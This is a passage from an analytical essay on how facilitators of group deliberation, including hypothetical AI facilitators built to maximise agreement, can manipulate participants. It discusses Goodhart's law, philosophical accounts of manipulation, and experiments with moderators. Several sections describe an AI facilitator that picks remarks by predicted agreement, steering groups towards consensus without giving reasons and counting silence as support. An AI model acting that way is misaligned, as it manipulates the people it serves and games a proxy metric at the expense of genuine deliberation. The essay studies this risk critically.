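# Manipulation Risk in Deliberative Systems That Optimise for Agreement

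## Deliberation, facilitation and the pursuit of agreement

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before they decide or advise on a shared question. It takes place in juries, committees, company boards and the assemblies of ordinary citizens that some governments convene on subjects such as electoral reform. Many of these groups have a facilitator, who runs the discussion but takes no part in the decision, and researchers have begun to give parts of that job to AI systems. Sponsors and designers often judge a facilitator, human or AI, by how far the group agrees at the end or how pleased its members are. A facilitator that works towards those results can move people to an outcome without giving them reasons for it, while they experience the process as kind and fair. Such influence is manipulation when it is wrongful and is neither rational persuasion nor coercion.

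In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe have five minutes to discuss how to split $100 between a flood-relief fund, a malaria charity and a forest trust. Before they talk, each privately writes down a split. Ana gives 60, 30 and 10, in that order, Ben gives 20, 60 and 20, and Chloe gives 20, 50 and 30. Without a facilitator, Ben would have explained what a mosquito net costs and what it prevents, Ana would have moved most of the way towards his split, and all three would have settled on 25, 55 and 20. Instead, a facilitator invites Ana to start and asks her to say more about the flood. The facilitator then says that everyone seems to want to help people in immediate danger, and asks whether the group could live with half for flood relief. Ben has not had a chance to explain the nets, but he and Chloe nod, and all three write 50, 35 and 15. Nobody has lied to them or threatened them, and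 afterwards they describe the discussion as friendly and fair.

No member of the group can see that the split would otherwise have been 25, 55, 20. Only a comparison of many groups, some with a facilitator and some without, could reveal the difference. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, and the invented case borrows its task. Groups of three helped to divide a real $7,200 among nine charities, three charities at a time. Participants privately chose a split, discussed it in typed messages for five minutes, and then privately chose again. In some rounds, a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots, acted as facilitator.

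### What deliberation is for

Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberation as mutual communication in which people weigh and reflect on preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern. They keep the definition minimal on purpose, so that "bad deliberation" is not a contradiction in terms. They contrast deliberation with aggregation, the counting of votes, though in practice most democracies talk first and vote afterwards. Talking first helps people understand the issue, their own interests and those of others. It also helps them agree where they can and, where they cannot, see exactly what they are voting on. A group that ends in a split vote may therefore have deliberated well.

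Deliberation is also meant to make decisions legitimate. *Norms of Deliberation* (Mansbridge, Hartz-Karp et al., 2006) says that theorists want criteria to help citizens judge how far they ought to obey a law that comes out of a deliberation. The philosopher Joshua Cohen wrote in 1989 that ideal deliberation aims at a "rationally motivated consensus", which means finding reasons that persuade everyone who is committed to acting on the result. Agreement reached without such reasons does not meet this aim. Cohen added that even ideal conditions do not guarantee consensus, and that the group votes if it cannot reach one.

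Later theorists loosened the ideal further. Many now hold that a group should seek consensus where interests and values are compatible, and otherwise try to clarify the conflict and reach a fair compromise. Mutual respect and the absence of coercive power have remained part of the ideal throughout, according to Bächtiger and colleagues, but the requirement of equality has changed a little. Early formulations seemed to require that every participant have equal influence on the result. Critics replied that this would give bad arguments the same weight as good ones, and the revised ideal is an equal opportunity to influence the result. Ben lacked that opportunity because Ana never heard his case for mosquito nets. If she had heard it and rejected it, he would have no complaint by this standard.

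### What a facilitator does

Most of a facilitator's work is modest. They explain the purpose and the ground rules, set the order of speakers, bring in the quiet ones, ask questions, watch the clock, write points on a flip chart, summarise, and sometimes test whether the group agrees. Democratic Audit's *Why facilitators are necessary to ensure high-quality public deliberation in citizens’ assemblies* (2018) stresses that facilitators give individual citizens space and make a complex discussion manageable by pulling views together. The facilitator in the charity case set the order, asked a question, summarised and tested for agreement, and these ordinary acts together changed where the money went.

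A show of hands tests for agreement by counting supporters. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, traditionally hums instead of voting, and Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, argues that a lack of disagreement is more important than agreement. On this account, a group has reached rough consensus when it has addressed every issue, even if it has not accommodated every one. A chair who follows Resnick looks for unanswered objections, and would probably have asked Ben what was bothering him.

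Facilitators also disagree about their goals. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), which describes the training of an AI facilitator, notes that some traditions of mediation aim at empowerment and mutual recognition, others at reframing the stories people tell about a dispute, and others at managing a process built around the parties' interests. There is no accepted measure of good facilitation, so anyone who wants to train or select a facilitator by a metric has to choose one.

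### Consensus, endorsement and sentiment

The usual choices are consensus, endorsement and sentiment. People often speak of them as if they were one thing.

Consensus is agreement by all or nearly all members of a group. Parisi and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 − D/E. D is the average squared difference between members' figures for the same charity, and E is the average squared difference between any two figures in the whole set. For the opening splits of Ana, Ben and Chloe, D is about 578 and E is 700, so α is about 0.17. The experimenters rescaled α to run from 0 to 100 using (300α + 100)/4, which puts the three friends at 38. When they all write 50, 35, 15, D falls to zero and the score is 100. It would also be 100 if they all wrote 25, 55, 20. The score measures only how close the members' figures are to one another, whatever split they chose and whatever their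 reasons.

Endorsement is how strongly a participant agrees with a particular statement, or how strongly a model predicts they would agree. Because endorsement applies to a text, a skilful drafter can raise it by rewording the statement without changing anyone's opinions.

Sentiment is the feeling that people express in or about the discussion. Researchers usually collect it with questionnaires. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), for example, participants rated statements about their group and their facilitator from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

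Three more invented groups, each with the same charities and a short statement to approve, show how far the measures can come apart:

| What happened | Consensus (0–100) | Endorsement (1–5) | Sentiment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a bitter argument all three write the same split, reject the draft statement and leave annoyed | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Each gives everything to a different charity, and all approve "The money should go where it does most good" | 0 | 5 | 4 |
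| A lively, good-humoured talk leaves everyone at their opening splits, and nobody likes the draft | 38 | 2 | 5 |

The group in the middle row has perfect endorsement but the lowest consensus score possible with three people and three charities. A sponsor who saw only the signed statement would think the matter was settled.

### Optimisation and Goodhart's law

To optimise is to repeatedly pick the available option that scores highest on a chosen quantity, called the objective. An engineer optimises when she trains a model on human ratings. She also optimises when she generates sixteen draft statements and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval, or tries five sets of instructions for a chatbot and keeps the one users liked best. A human facilitator optimises more slowly, by repeating what pleased previous clients. Neither needs to intend any effect beyond a better score.

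This approach is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, when the English health service set a target to improve access to family doctors, some practices stopped taking bookings more than a couple of days ahead. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* cites a survey in which 30% of patients said that their practice would not let them book three or more working days in advance. The article points out that regulation by targets assumes that "what is omitted does not matter".

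The same thing can happen in a meeting. Suppose six points bear on a decision and a facilitator has four ways of closing the discussion. She can let the talk run out, which leaves 40% of the group in agreement and three of the points aired. She can draw out the quiet members, which brings agreement to 60% and airs all six. Agreement rises with the number of points aired in these two cases, so an observer who had seen only them would reasonably treat agreement as a sign of good discussion. But she can also propose wording vague enough for almost anyone to accept, which brings agreement to 90% and airs three points, or call for a show of hands as soon as the most senior person has spoken, which brings agreement to 95% and airs one. If her objective is agreement, she will choose the show of hands, the method that airs the fewest points.

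Let M be the measure and V the thing of value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of AI failures, points out that a positive correlation between M and V across ordinary cases does not establish that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V. The correlation describes cases people have already observed, but an optimiser searches all the cases it can reach, and some of those may be unlike any observed before.

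The resulting harm depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, especially on how often that gap is very large. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows mathematically that as extreme gaps become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, stronger selection on the measure first becomes useless and then makes the expected result worse. In a discussion, the gap is the agreement that comes from anything other than good reasons, such as fatigue, deference, vague wording or time pressure. If these produce near-unanimity more easily than argument does, they will account for most near-unanimous groups.

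*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that not every proxy turns harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the real goal. The outcome depends on the measure, the options and the setting. For example, a facilitator whose only way to raise agreement was to answer objections could maximise agreement fairly safely.

### Why agreement is a tempting target

Agreement is quick and cheap to measure, because a computer can turn a few numbers from each participant into a score before the session ends. Judging the quality of the discussion takes more time and money. Mansbridge and colleagues wanted to find out what practitioners regard as good deliberation, so they offered professional facilitators $1,000 each to watch four hours of tape and note the good and problematic moments in their own words. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, list several existing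 scales for the quality of deliberation but still call on researchers to develop benchmarks for it.

People like agreement, too. The ten facilitators in the study by Mansbridge and colleagues judged discussions mainly by the group's atmosphere and its progress on the task, and a majority explicitly favoured consensus. One marked it as problematic that "Jim, angry farmer, hasn't changed his ideas". Some facilitators do see the danger, and another criticised a facilitator for seeming to push too far for common ground. Facilitators also have a commercial reason to please people, because satisfied clients hire them again. Designers of AI systems face a similar incentive, since users may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to productive disagreement, as Enríquez and colleagues observe. Parisi and colleagues told participants that groups with more consensus would carry more weight in the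 final payout. This gave them a reason to take the task seriously, but also a reason to converge that was unrelated to the charities.

The facilitators in the 2006 study valued warmth and humour largely because people who feel safe speak frankly and challenge one another, and agreement that survives frank challenge is worth having. But an agreement score doesn't measure whether that challenge took place, so it is the same whether or not the group considered Ben's reasons. Nor does it distinguish a dissenter who changed her mind from one who gave way because she was tired, was outnumbered, or did not want to spoil a pleasant afternoon. It also doesn't measure whether the conclusion is sound, since three people can agree on a wasteful split as readily as on a good one. Enríquez and colleagues warn that an AI system could produce consensus without human deliberation, and so without the civic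 learning that makes agreement valuable.

### The systems in question

Four kinds of system raise the problem, and they differ in what they count as success:

- Human-run assemblies, from citizens' juries of 15 to 20 people to assemblies of 150 or more, where facilitators guide members towards a recommendation and clients judge the result.
- Opinion-mapping platforms such as Polis, where people post short statements and vote on one another's, and software uses the votes to find points of agreement and division.
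- AI mediators such as the Habermas Machine, which, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe it, turns written opinions into group statements meant for the participants' approval.
- Live AI facilitators, which post questions, summaries and suggestions while people are still talking, either to the whole group or privately to single members, two arrangements that *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares.

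## What separates facilitation from manipulation

The facilitator changed where the money went by asking Ana to say more about the flood, without lying or making threats. Whether that was manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most proposals by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It also covers proposals that combine these views, and a few philosophers who think no definition will work.

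Defining manipulation as "wrongful influence" does not settle which influences are wrongful, so most philosophers prefer to describe the influence first and judge it afterwards. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's guilt to find a hidden bomb seems to manipulate her, and also seems to be right to do so. A manipulative remark therefore needs a justification, but it takes a further argument to show that it has none. In a deliberation that argument is usually short, because the members came to exchange reasons and will ask other people to respect the result because it came from that exchange.

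Suppose an AI facilitator drafts eight remarks whenever the conversation pauses, predicts how much each would raise the group's agreement, and posts the one with the highest prediction.

### Rival accounts of manipulation

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason does not separate it from facilitation, because the definition is too narrow when read strictly and too broad when read loosely. The strict reading fits a subliminal advertisement that gets viewers to buy a cola without their noticing any message, though real subliminal advertising is almost certainly much weaker than its reputation. It excludes most of what people call manipulation in daily life, because someone who gives in to nagging or a guilt trip has usually thought about it. The loose reading counts any non-rational influence, which includes graphic warnings about smoking and a clean shirt at a job interview.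 Participants read the AI facilitator's remarks and think before they answer, so it never manipulates them on the strict reading, but on the loose reading even its greetings count as manipulation.

Gorin (2014) raises a different objection to the idea in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* In his example, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming, which she knows will not win her the election. She finds out which other policies are popular, adopts them regardless of her own views, argues for them persuasively and wins. She then pushes through emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones, so the voters followed good arguments to a sound conclusion. He still thinks she manipulated them, because she would have used any argument that worked. If he is right, the AI facilitator could manipulate people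 even if it posted only sound arguments.

The trickery account, which the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is the model case, since he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. In the charity discussion, "everyone seems to want to help people in immediate danger" might fit too. The statement is probably true, but it directs attention to sudden dangers and away from malaria.

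The account has more trouble with open pressure. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a husband who threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats the food he has cooked. This looks like a plain case of manipulation, even though she need not end up with a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle has since widened his account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgment. Ben makes that mistake if he still thinks the nets are the better buy but writes down 50, 35, 15 because he cannot face the awkwardness of saying so. It is less clear that everyone who yields to pressure is making a mistake, since keeping the peace is sometimes worth fifteen dollars.

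Other philosophers treat pressure as central to manipulation. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced she needs it. She could refuse, but that would be awkward, so she takes it to stay on good terms with him. This influence lies between persuasion and coercion, as does a remark such as "we're nearly there, it's just Ben now".

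But plenty of manipulation involves no pressure. Gorin describes a doctor who has already decided not to give a very old patient an expensive treatment, but would rather she turned it down herself. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, instead of saying that 90% do, and she declines. Because of cases like this, most defenders of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. An AI facilitator that found wording too vague for anyone to dislike would raise agreement without pressuring anyone.

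*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. This definition explains why online targeting makes people uneasy, and it clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. It also clearly classes the AI facilitator as manipulative, because participants see the remark it posts but not the seven it rejected or the rule it used to choose.

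The standard objection to the hidden-influence account is that some manipulation is visible. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the case of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels. She can know exactly what he is doing and cancel anyway. Klenk's second objection concerns a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride. If the customer sees through him, the account implies that he did not manipulate the customer, so whether he manipulated anyone depends on how alert the customer was. The account would also make it too easy for the operator of the AI facilitator to avoid the charge of manipulation. Publishing the selection rule would be enough, even if the remarks and their effect on the group stayed the same.

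Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is indifferent influence. M acts manipulatively towards S if and only if M aims for S to do, think or feel something through some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons for it. Klenk first called such influence "careless", but dropped the word in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) because many manipulators take great care over everything except whether they reveal reasons. The example there is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which picks videos to hold people's attention. If it offers someone an extremist video, that is not because the video gives that person a reason to watch it.

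Klenk's account fits the AI facilitator closely, because predicted agreement fully explains what it posts. A good argument for mosquito nets may rank first of the eight, but only because it scored well on predicted agreement. The account does not require facilitators to be cold, because Klenk counts a picture or a display of emotion as revealing reasons if it helps people act on reasons that they recognise.

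One objection to the indifference account is that it counts too much as manipulation. Many sellers do not care whether their pitch shows customers a reason to buy, and parents often steer small children without explaining why. Klenk accepts that both are manipulation but denies that manipulation is always wrong. On this view, it is wrong where the setting calls for persuasion. This reply is weak for a street market, where hardly anyone expects persuasion in the full sense, but much stronger for a deliberation. The indifference account is the most useful of the five for systems that select words by their effect on agreement, because it places the fault in the selection rule, which an engineer can change.

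### Manipulation without intention

Some philosophers think manipulation requires intent, such as Iago's intent to ruin Othello. They would conclude that an AI facilitator cannot manipulate if it picks the highest-scoring remark without intending anything. Others say that such a facilitator manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely manipulation-like.

Even among people, the intention to mislead is less important than it seems. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and it is plausible that Joan is manipulating them even though she has no conscious wish to make them feel that way. Marcia Baron argues that aiming to get one's way and being reckless about how is enough for manipulation. A facilitator who wants a unanimous result by five o'clock and does not much mind how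 it comes about meets that description, even without intending to mislead anyone.

For machines, Klenk replaces intention with function. Klenk's Cardiff University blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) treats an influence as non-accidental if the system's optimisation goal explains it. If a software fault drops one of Ben's messages and the group agrees sooner as a result, the influence is accidental. But suppose the system keeps posting "it sounds as though we're close" because, in the groups it learned from, dissenters tended to go quiet after that sentence. This influence is non-accidental even though nobody planned it, and it will recur.

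Klenk also suspected that machines face an obstacle in principle, because most could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. That is out of date, because current language models can set out the reasons for and against a proposal and explain why each one matters. But a system that can give reasons may still choose its words for other purposes, as Gorin's candidate did.

Whether the system's designers are manipulating users is a separate question. Klenk suggests asking whether they would have chosen a feature even if it had shown users no reasons. A meditation app's reminders, for example, are manipulative if its makers would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app. The answer is guesswork for a human facilitator, but an engineer can run something closer to an experiment on the AI facilitator. The engineer can take the winning remark, remove the reasons, adjust the wording until the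 predicted agreement is the same, and check whether the system would still post it.

A sponsor who chose agreement as the objective, and never looked at how the system reached it, would be reckless in Baron's sense. A designer who had no warning that the objective could lead to steering has a better excuse, at least the first time. Several parties are also likely to share responsibility. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that dozens of people may work on a single campaign advertisement, so an account that depends on the manipulator's beliefs has to specify whose beliefs count. With an AI facilitator, one company may train the model, another may write its instructions, and a city council may buy the result. An investigator who starts from function avoids this difficulty, because they can establish what the system's words were selected to do before deciding whom to blame.

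Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, raises a deeper problem for accounts that define manipulation by the influencer's state of mind. In Noggle's 1996 version, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own view of what is ideal for the other person. Werner imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student to make her afraid. The principal sincerely believes that fear is the right state for someone like her, so on this account he is not manipulating her. Werner's more extreme character, Egon, believes that other people are in their ideal condition when they serve him, so on the same account he can deceive them and play on their feelings without manipulating them.

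The account also wrongly classifies some respectful treatment as manipulation. If professional habit makes the principal treat the student with respect for an afternoon, he counts as manipulating her because he is leading her away from what he thinks is ideal for her.

A milder version of Egon is a facilitator who believes that conflict is unhealthy and that people are better off when they agree. If we judge him by his own ideals, nothing he does to get a group to agree counts as manipulation, and the more strongly he holds his belief, the harder it is to accuse him of it. This is a realistic possibility, since most of the facilitators Mansbridge and colleagues studied openly favoured consensus.

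Werner does not think we can simply use the standards of the person influenced instead, because someone who has learned to be submissive may have ideals that a manipulator can exploit. Objective standards are no easy substitute either, since there may be no objective answer to how angry or hopeful someone should be. According to Werner, one clear advantage of accounts such as Klenk's and Susser and colleagues' is that they state at least some of their criteria as norms for the interaction itself.

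### Communicative and strategic action

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas built his theory of communication on norms of that sort. He distinguishes communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which they try to get others to do what they want. An introduction to his work from Tufts University gives threats and payments as examples of strategic action. These are open, but strategic action is concealed when someone pretends to seek understanding while working towards a result.

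Concealed strategic action comes in two forms, which a lecture from ATLAS.ti, a maker of qualitative research software, distinguishes by whether the person knows what they are doing. Habermas used "manipulation" only for the deliberate form. In a 1982 passage that Gross quotes, the manipulator deceives the other participants. In what Habermas called systematically distorted communication, participants deceive themselves about acting strategically.

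The distinction suits deliberation because deliberation depends on trust about what kind of conversation is taking place. Someone haggling over a used car discounts what the dealer says, and the dealer expects it. People in a citizens' assembly are less guarded, especially with the facilitator, who has no stake in the decision and is there to help. A facilitator who is working towards a result relies on that trust. He can deceive people without saying anything false, by giving the impression that he is only helping them to understand one another. Whether such a conversation has to end in agreement is a separate question from whether people were open about what they were doing.

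Habermas's second category also covers the facilitator who sincerely believes in harmony. He steers the group but has persuaded himself that he is only helping it see what it thinks. He is not lying, and on Noggle's early account he is not manipulating anyone.

This account fits an AI facilitator less well, because the system may have no view of its own conduct to be wrong about. But participants still treat its remarks as attempts to help them understand one another, when the system selected those remarks for their effect. If anyone deceived them, it was whoever told them the system was a neutral helper.

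Real deliberation always involves some strategy. Ana wants money for the flood and will argue for it as well as she can. Noggle reports that the political theorist Nathaniel Klemp proposes a middle category, "strategic persuasion", which is less desirable than open reasoning but still legitimate in politics. Ana may use strategic persuasion because the others know which side she is on, but a facilitator may not, because the role requires having no side.

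### Tests for a facilitator's influence

Facilitators could build a checklist from this literature, though it does not contain a finished one. Each test below is based on something manipulators often do, and each gives wrong answers in some cases.

One test is whether the influence works through reasons that the participants can assess. This applies Klenk's criterion from the perspective of the people being influenced. Noggle describes a stricter version by the political theorist Keith Dowding, in which persuaders should offer only the reasons that convinced them and be willing to change their minds. A facilitator has no position to defend, so the nearest equivalent is to pass on the participants' own reasons in a form that the others can examine.

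The test is too strict about trivial influences. Coffee and a friendly welcome fail it because they influence people without giving them reasons, but offering them isn't wrong. The test is also too lenient about good arguments, because it allows them even when someone uses them to manipulate. Gorin imagines someone who plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and spends the meantime giving his victim honest advice and sound arguments so that the victim will believe him. Every piece of advice passes the test. In a meeting, the equivalent is a facilitator who repeats only true and relevant points, nearly all of them from one side.

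According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Strudler holds that influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. A facilitator can test for this by imagining explaining the influence to the group. Saying "I'm calling on Ben because he hasn't spoken yet" would do no harm, but the others would object at once to "I'm calling on Ana first because whoever speaks first tends to set the terms."

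But disclosing pressure does not remove it. Janice's father could tell her that he was trying to make her feel guilty, and she might still cancel her trip. Similarly, a chair who says "I'll be very disappointed if we don't all agree" is openly pressuring the group. The political scientist James Fishkin, quoted by Noggle, proposes a more demanding standard, under which people have been manipulated if a message was meant to change their views in a way that they would not accept after thinking about it under good conditions. This standard covers the chair's remark, but applying it requires a judgment that nobody can make during the meeting.

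One test for manipulation is whether the influence favours an outcome. An argument from the political scientist William Riker, whose work Noggle discusses, poses a problem for this test. The chairman of an aviation club arranged a series of votes about which planes to lease so that his own preference would win. Riker defended him, arguing that different voting orders would have produced different winners, so no neutral agenda was available. Facilitation can't be fully neutral either, since somebody has to speak first and every summary leaves something out.

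The Stanford Encyclopedia has a reply to arguments of this kind: passengers on a crowded train cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. By that standard, the chairman can be blamed for picking an agenda because of the result it will produce, but not merely for having one that affects the result. Likewise, a facilitator may correct a wrong figure even if this helps one side, provided she would have corrected the other side's error as readily.

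If the test looks only for a preferred outcome, it will also miss a bias in agreement-seeking systems. The AI facilitator does not prefer flood relief to malaria and would push a group towards either, so its designers could honestly say that it favours no outcome. Across many groups, however, it would favour whatever is easiest to agree on, which might be the first proposal, the midpoint or the most confident speaker's view.

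One test is whether people can decline to agree without unpleasant consequences. It comes from Faden, Beauchamp and King's example of a doctor whose patient could refuse a drug only by displeasing him. Some such consequences are unavoidable in a group, because a person who holds out uses up everyone's time and perhaps their patience, so the test should be whether the facilitator adds to them, for instance by naming the last person who disagrees. The test does not protect people who have been tricked. Even if the doctor in Gorin's example had been willing to provide the treatment, and his patient had been free to insist on it, the way he gave her the figures would have removed her wish to do so.

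One question that helps separate facilitation from manipulation is whether people can correct how the facilitator represents them. Werner comes closest to addressing it in a closing sketch of what caring about not manipulating someone would require. The influencer would have to allow for differences between the two people, know the limits of their own knowledge, and be willing to discuss the other person's reasons openly. Werner is writing about what is good for a person. Applying the point to a summary of what a person thinks goes slightly further, but in both cases one party speaks for another and may get it wrong.

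The right to correct a summary works best against misstatement. Every summary leaves something out, and a participant can find each sentence about herself accurate without noticing that someone else's best argument is missing. Corrections also come after the others have read the first version. And a person whose opinion has already shifted under pressure will approve a summary that reports the shift.

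### Two remarks at the same moment

In another version of the charity discussion, Ana has proposed half for flood relief, but this time Ben manages to say that a mosquito net costs very little and that he doubts flood relief would save as many lives. Chloe has not spoken. With half of the five minutes left, the facilitator could post "Ana, how would you answer Ben's point about the nets?" or "We seem to be coming together around half for flood relief."

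| Test | "Ana, how would you answer Ben's point?" | "We seem to be coming together around half" |
|---|---|---|
| Works through reasons people can assess | Yes. It asks for a reason, which Ben and Chloe can then judge | No. The only reason it offers is that others agree, and so far only Ana has said so |
| Survives being announced | Yes. "I'd like to hear an answer before we move on" spoils nothing | No. "I'm saying this because people tend to go along" would put Ben on his guard |
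| Favours an outcome | Slightly. It keeps the case for malaria alive | Yes. It favours half for flood relief |
| People can decline without cost | Nearly. Ana may be embarrassed if she has no answer | No. Ben has to contradict the facilitator and, as far as he can tell, the group |
| People can correct how they are represented | Yes. Ben can say that this was not his point | Partly. Ben can object, but the remark has already counted Chloe's silence as support |

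The question to Ana is much better, but it can still be manipulative in some settings. If the facilitator demands answers to objections against flood relief but lets objections against malaria funding pass, the money will drift towards malaria, and nobody could detect this from one message because each looks exemplary.

Restating a proposal is not always steering either. If all three members had said they could live with half, "we seem to be coming together around half" would have been a fair report, and useful to people who had lost track. Other people's opinions can also be evidence, particularly if those people know something about malaria. But here the remark reports an agreement that does not exist yet, and may help to create it. A better version would be: "Ana proposes half for flood relief. Ben doubts it because of the nets. Chloe, what do you think?" This restates the proposal just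 as clearly, and also shows that Ben has doubts and Chloe has not spoken. It is still imperfect, because it puts Chloe on the spot a little.

Suppose the AI facilitator posts the question to Ana. It may do so because, in the groups it learned from, answering an objection with half the time left raised agreement more than restating the proposal did. Its behaviour looks good in the transcript, but on Klenk's account it was still indifferent to reasons and asked a good question because good questions scored highest. With thirty seconds left, Ana has no time to answer, and restating the proposal is now predicted to raise agreement more, so the same system announces that the group is coming together around half.

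## How human groups and facilitators produce agreement without persuasion

A few experiments have measured how far human facilitators steer groups. This is hard to measure because leaders and groups usually choose each other. If a union official chairs a meeting that ends up backing the union, the members may have already supported the union. Randomly assigning leaders rules out that explanation.

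Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a national discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state in the Gulf of Guinea. The organisers picked discussion leaders at random from a pool of civil society leaders and public officials, and some led more than one group. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, report that differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' answers, and that opinions moved towards the leader's own preferences.

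Chance alone could produce a figure close to one-third. If twenty leaders with no influence ran three groups each, the leader's identity would still "explain" about 19/59, or 32%, of the variation between the sixty groups, because averages of three groups differ by luck. Humphreys and colleagues posted a note on interpreting the figure, with a confidence interval, alongside their data. The direction of the movement is better evidence, since groups would not move towards their leaders' preferences by luck. But the researchers recorded those preferences a week after the discussions, so some leaders may have picked up their opinions from their groups. Spada and Vreeland think this unlikely, because the leaders would have had to be highly influential and highly malleable. Their argument depends on the one-third figure as evidence of influence, since a leader who merely absorbed the group's opinion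 need not have influenced anyone.

### Moderators who take sides

Spada and Vreeland avoided the problem by choosing the moderators' preferences themselves. In 2007, 107 Yale students on a politics course decided their own coursework by majority vote. The result was binding, and the students did not know they were in an experiment. In 24 small groups, each moderated by a graduate student, they discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and the exam for another 15, with a secret ballot after each discussion. The researchers randomly assigned moderators either to keep their opinions to themselves or to read out three short statements supporting one option, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote. Partisan moderators could also nod or shake their heads, but could not show their views in any other way.

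With a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted for one short and one long paper over three short ones. Support was 20.5 percentage points higher when the moderator favoured the long paper. With neutral moderators, 94% of students voted for a midterm and a smaller final over one cumulative final, but support was about 20 points lower when moderators spoke in favour of the cumulative final. Pushing students towards the option they already liked had less effect, partly because few students were left to win over. The partisan moderators had complained that the script paralysed them and left them with no influence.

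Some of the students were probably persuaded, but the moderators still steered them, because they used their position to make one side's case three times. The moderators did give reasons, and none was misleading. One was that coming up with an idea is the hardest part of a paper, so three papers need three ideas. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the argument from that of the moderator's endorsement. The professor had already given the whole class the information in the scripts, which suggests that it mattered who repeated it and when, though a timely reminder can also be a good reason. The secret ballot makes it unlikely that students were only being polite to the moderator.

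Moderators without a script can go much further. Spada sat in on weekly meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide how the city spends its money. He watched moderators openly coerce participants by interrupting, shouting, and warning that people who criticised the city government would get no funding for their projects.

### Choosing the question and the words

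A chair who controls the agenda may not need to argue to get agreement. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a proposal for federal money to improve poor neighbourhoods. About 300 residents came, most of them hostile, and some demanded to know why they had taken no part in drawing up the proposal. The official in charge asked for a show of hands for and against each component, such as a health clinic. An observer thought it "a little like asking who favors motherhood". Residents could hardly vote against a clinic, and nobody offered them a vote on their complaint about being left out of the planning.

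Leaving options out can also produce agreement in a questionnaire. In Arnstein's day, survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the women answered without knowing what else was available, and they assumed that a modest request had the best chance. Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible.

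People can agree to a proposal whose wording hides the decisive fact. Arnstein describes neighbourhood councils whose members signed a proposal for a centre that would bring doctors, welfare staff and employment specialists under one roof. Nobody told them that the centre would only refer residents to the existing queues at agencies across town.

Arnstein picked these cases to make an argument, and none has a comparison group, so they show how agenda control works but not how much difference it usually makes. Someone also has to set the agenda, as Riker pointed out in defending the aviation club's chairman. But the New Haven officials were at fault because they left out the one question that many residents had come to ask.

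### The cost of objecting

Chairs can steer a group, but members also put pressure on one another. The economist Timur Kuran calls the result preference falsification, in which people publicly state a preference different from the one they would express in a secret ballot. *Chameleon voters and public choice* (Kuran, 1987) showed that under open voting a policy that few people want may win strong public support. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used the same idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. For example, in September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure.

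In the model, people weigh their reputation against their integrity. Let x, between 0 and 1, be how strongly someone privately opposes the existing order, and let S be the share of people they expect to oppose it publicly. They oppose it publicly when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F is the social reward for joining the opponents, and f is the social reward for joining the supporters. Each grows with the size of its camp. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. In the simple case where F(S) = 1 + S, f(s) = 1 + s and N(z) = z, the rule reduces to x > 1 − S.

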